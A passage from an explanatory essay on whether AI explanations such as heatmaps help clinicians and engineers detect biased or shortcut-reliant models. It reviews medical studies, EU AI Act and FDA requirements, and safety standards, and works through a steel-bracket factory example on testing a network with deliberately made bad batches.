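The clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. The table shows how their accuracy changed. Its figures come from Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, except those for the biased model with explanations, which come from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

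| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

The biased models lowered accuracy by eleven points, and the heatmaps recovered only about two of those points. If the same effects held in practice, AI with heatmaps would lower overall accuracy once more than about a third of cases involved a biased model. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A doctor can't tell from a bright patch over a rib that the model is estimating the patient's age. Telling doctors "this model predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80" might have worked much better, but someone would first have to discover that pattern.

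People can also accept a model's wrong answers too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The 30% error rate is probably much higher than a hospital would tolerate, so the size of the effect may not carry over to practice. Still, a person who sees a model's answer before judging the case is not an independent check on the model.

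### Studies in which explanations helped

Some recent results are more favourable to explanations. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asked 4,302 paid online workers to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. They randomly assigned participants to work without AI, with its predictions, or with its predictions and explanations, and found that the explanations improved performance. The participants were lay people reading text, where an explanation can point to words they might otherwise overlook.

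*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) gives an example of how a heatmap can help users of a tool that suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. For one person with Noonan syndrome, whose syndrome the AI had correctly identified, users who saw explanations improved more than those who saw only the prediction. An expert thought the heatmap had drawn attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. But participants did not seem to distinguish the heatmap from another explanation that scored whole regions of the face, and they used the two names interchangeably.

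Explanations can add little to specialists' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The study is one of only eight, or 15.7% of those covered, that the review rates as having a low risk of bias. In another of the eight, 118 people compared explanation methods, and counterfactuals did better than LIME and LRP on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants weren't medical experts, and greater trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

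An explanation can therefore help someone use a good model without helping them recognise a bad one. The people who benefit most from a model's advice may also be the most vulnerable when that advice is wrong. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) reports that AI improves sensitivity more for junior radiologists than for senior ones. In the mammogram experiment, the least experienced readers were misled the most.

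To find out whether users would notice a problem, a company has to show them examples that have one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did this in ten cases, shuffling the features and their contributions to create false explanations of an insulin dose without telling the doctors. A factory could similarly include a few maps from a network known to rely on the background, then count how many its engineers reject.

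Explanations may be more useful to the people who build a model, particularly if its features have names. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The problem with this feature is easy to see, because the visit reflects someone's judgement that the patient is dying, and the prediction could fail if visiting habits change. A doctor would find it much harder to spot a problem like this in a heatmap during a busy shift.

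### What do laws and standards require?

The best-known legal requirement is in Article 13 of the EU AI Act (2024). As Haufe and colleagues note, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy and robustness, and Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for certain biases. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

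None of these articles explicitly requires a developer to show which features a model relies on. A heatmap might help satisfy the duty on interpretation even if nobody had tested whether it was correct. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) cites an analysis by Walke and colleagues that found the Act's rules so abstract that specific explainability metrics are hard to derive from them. The paper proposes making correctness part of the definition of an explanation, which would help because several definitions it reviewed only require an explanation to make something understandable.

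An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, most of the duties would probably not apply to the network that checks brackets, because the Act largely leaves aircraft to aviation law.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that supports decisions about drugs. The FDA asks a company to state the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role, called its context of use. The company then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company needs stronger evidence when the risk is higher.

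One of the FDA's examples resembles the bracket factory. A company uses a camera system to check how full each vial of a drug is, but it also measures the volume in a sample of vials before releasing a batch. The model has less influence because another measurement could catch its mistakes. The guidance mainly describes evidence about data, training and performance in the context of use. A company could include tests for shortcuts, but the guidance does not make them a general requirement.

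Malcom and Smith report that the FDA has called for software that advises clinicians to have transparent or explainable logic, so that clinicians can review the reasoning. The Michigan trial gives reason to doubt that such a review would catch a biased image model.

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment whose failure could hurt people. Its general standard, IEC 61508, limits the rate of dangerous failures. At the second of the standard's four safety levels, a system in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Testing alone can rarely show this. If a system has a probability *p* of failing in any hour, the probability of *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Showing with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million hours, or 340 years,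 without a failure.

The standard therefore also covers how engineers specify, build and check a system. Aviation software has similar rules under DO-178C, where developers trace source code to requirements, which helps reviewers find code that does something nobody asked for. A neural network can also learn a shortcut nobody asked for, but reviewers can't find it in a line of code.

Newer documents try to adapt these ideas to machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for developers to provide an assurance argument backed by evidence. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the system's operating conditions, show that the data represent them, and provide evidence that performance will carry over to new data. It also asks them to identify who needs explanations,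 including people other than the pilot or controller, and document the methods for providing them.

| Document | Evidence about performance | Evidence about learned patterns |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suitable accuracy and robustness | Information for interpreting outputs, but no explicit test of reliance |
| FDA draft guidance | Performance in the context of use | No general requirement |
| IEC 61508 | Limits on dangerous failures | Evidence about design and development, but not written for learned patterns |
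| ISO/PAS 8800 | Evidence for a safety argument | Depends on what the argument needs |
| EASA concept paper | Performance across the operating conditions | Explanations for people who need them, but no set test for shortcuts |

EASA's paper comes closest to calling for evidence about learned patterns. But a developer could carefully follow any of these documents and still not test for the shortcut that matters, so decision-makers have to work out which test they need.

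### What could go wrong with the brackets?

The factory has good reasons to use a network. *AI That Enables Real-Time Analysis of Steel Microstructure Using X-Ray Diffraction* (Benrabah, Geandier and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on more than 40,000 data sets to estimate the phases in steel. Its error is about 2%, comparable to conventional analysis, and it gives an answer in milliseconds. For Ti–6Al–4V, Yue and colleagues reported an average error within 1.6 percentage points of conventional methods.

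Suppose the bracket network has the same average error when the factory tests it on past production. All the brackets went through the same heat treatment, so their beta fractions were between 8% and 10%. A network that answered 9% for every image would never be wrong by more than one percentage point. It would seem more accurate than the real network without measuring anything in the image. A network that recognised the detector's usual background and gave the usual answer could do equally well.

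Then a temperature sensor in the furnace fails, and a batch comes out with 2% beta phase. The beta rings are much fainter than usual, but the detector and its background noise are unchanged. A network that relies on the background noise still estimates 9%, and the factory releases the batch. Monitoring the network's outputs doesn't reveal the error, because 9% is a normal estimate.

A heatmap made before the failure might have given a warning, as the attention maps did for the two titanium networks. But the rings are the most prominent structures in a diffraction image, and maps tend to mark such structures anyway, as they did in the watermark experiment. So a map that marks the rings would not be enough to rule out a problem with the network.

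The factory lacks evidence about bad batches, which it can get by making some on purpose. It could print 12 small test pieces and heat them in three ways to produce four with about 2% beta phase, four with 9% and four with 16%. It would then image them in random order on the same detector on the same day, so that the background could not reveal which piece was which. A network that uses the rings should give clearly different estimates for the three groups, while one that uses the background should give roughly the same estimate for all of them.

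Twelve pieces are enough because the expected differences are large. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, the average of four errors has a standard error of 0.8, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.1. The expected difference is 7 points, about six times that standard error.

The factory also needs to know the true beta fractions, and this is harder than it sounds. *X-ray diffraction for phase identification in Ti-based alloys* notes that there were no dedicated reports on how accurate the technique is for these alloys. Comparisons with electron microscopes show large disagreements:

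- In *Contrasting Irradiation Behavior of Dual Phases in Ti-6Al-4V Alloy at Low-Temperature* (2024), the heights of the X-ray peaks gave a beta fraction of 22%. A map made by electron backscatter diffraction (EBSD), which identifies the crystal structure at each point on a polished surface, gave about 10%.
- In *Correction of Electron Back-scattered Diffraction datasets using an evolutionary algorithm* (2019), EBSD initially found 3.4% beta phase in a sample. An ordinary electron image of the same sample, in which the beta phase looks lighter, gave 9.9%.

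A 6% limit would reject the second sample by one measurement and accept it by the other. These disagreements are much larger than the network's reported error. The factory therefore has to specify one measurement method in its 6% rule and use it for all 12 pieces. The test can still expose a network that ignores the rings, because the three groups should differ under any reasonable measurement method.

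Suppose each piece costs €500 to print, heat and measure, so the test costs €6,000. If releasing a bad batch would cost €300,000, the test is worth doing if it has at least a 2% chance of preventing one such release. Measuring a piece from every batch would be safer, but would cost €500,000 a year at 1,000 batches a year. Checking one batch in 50 at random would cost €10,000 a year and would miss a given bad batch 98% of the time.

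A second temperature sensor might be the cheapest protection against this fault, but it wouldn't detect a problem with the powder. The factory would also have to repeat the 12-piece test after retraining the network or replacing the detector.

### When is monitored performance enough?

Many people would say this asks too much of a model. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials have shown that it works, although nobody fully understands how. On this view, a model that performs well in actual use, and continues to do so under monitoring, needs no further justification.

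*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) similarly gives clinicians seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, including whether researchers studied patients like theirs, what happens when the model is wrong, and who is accountable. None of the questions is about which features the model relies on.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites large prospective trials, including the breast-screening trial MASAI, as emerging evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' workload by up to 44% in some kinds of screening without cancer detection falling by more than an acceptable margin. Such trials test the model together with radiologists in real clinics, including how the radiologists react to its mistakes. The results already include the effect of any shortcut the model relies on there. They are therefore better evidence than any heatmap for deciding whether to use the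 same system in similar clinics.

Monitoring is also enough when mistakes do little harm and are soon discovered. If scientists use a network like the one for steel to steer an experiment, they can analyse the same data conventionally afterwards. A wrong estimate might waste a day at the X-ray source, but they would find the error in the later analysis.

Checking batches is much less useful for rare failures. By the same calculation as for the safety standard, a factory that checks 1,000 batches and finds no wrong estimates can be 95% confident only that the network is wrong about fewer than 3 batches in 1,000. If the furnace fails once in 2,000 batches, those checks may not include a failure. The factory also has to choose which batches to check without looking at the network's answers. If it measures only the batches that the network rejects, it will never find one that the network wrongly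 passed.

Monitoring accuracy also reveals a failure only after a delay. Suppose the first hospital in the earlier example monitors its marker-only model and then adopts the second hospital's way of placing markers, which lowers the model's accuracy from 95% to 50%. The hospital should expect about 10 errors instead of 1 among the next 20 patients with a confirmed diagnosis, so it would notice the drop quickly once the diagnoses arrived. But if it sees 40 patients a day and confirming a diagnosis takes two weeks, the model will have assessed 560 patients by the time the first result comes back, and been wrong about roughly 280 of them. If the hospital had known that the model relied on the marker, it could have stopped using the model before changing the procedure.
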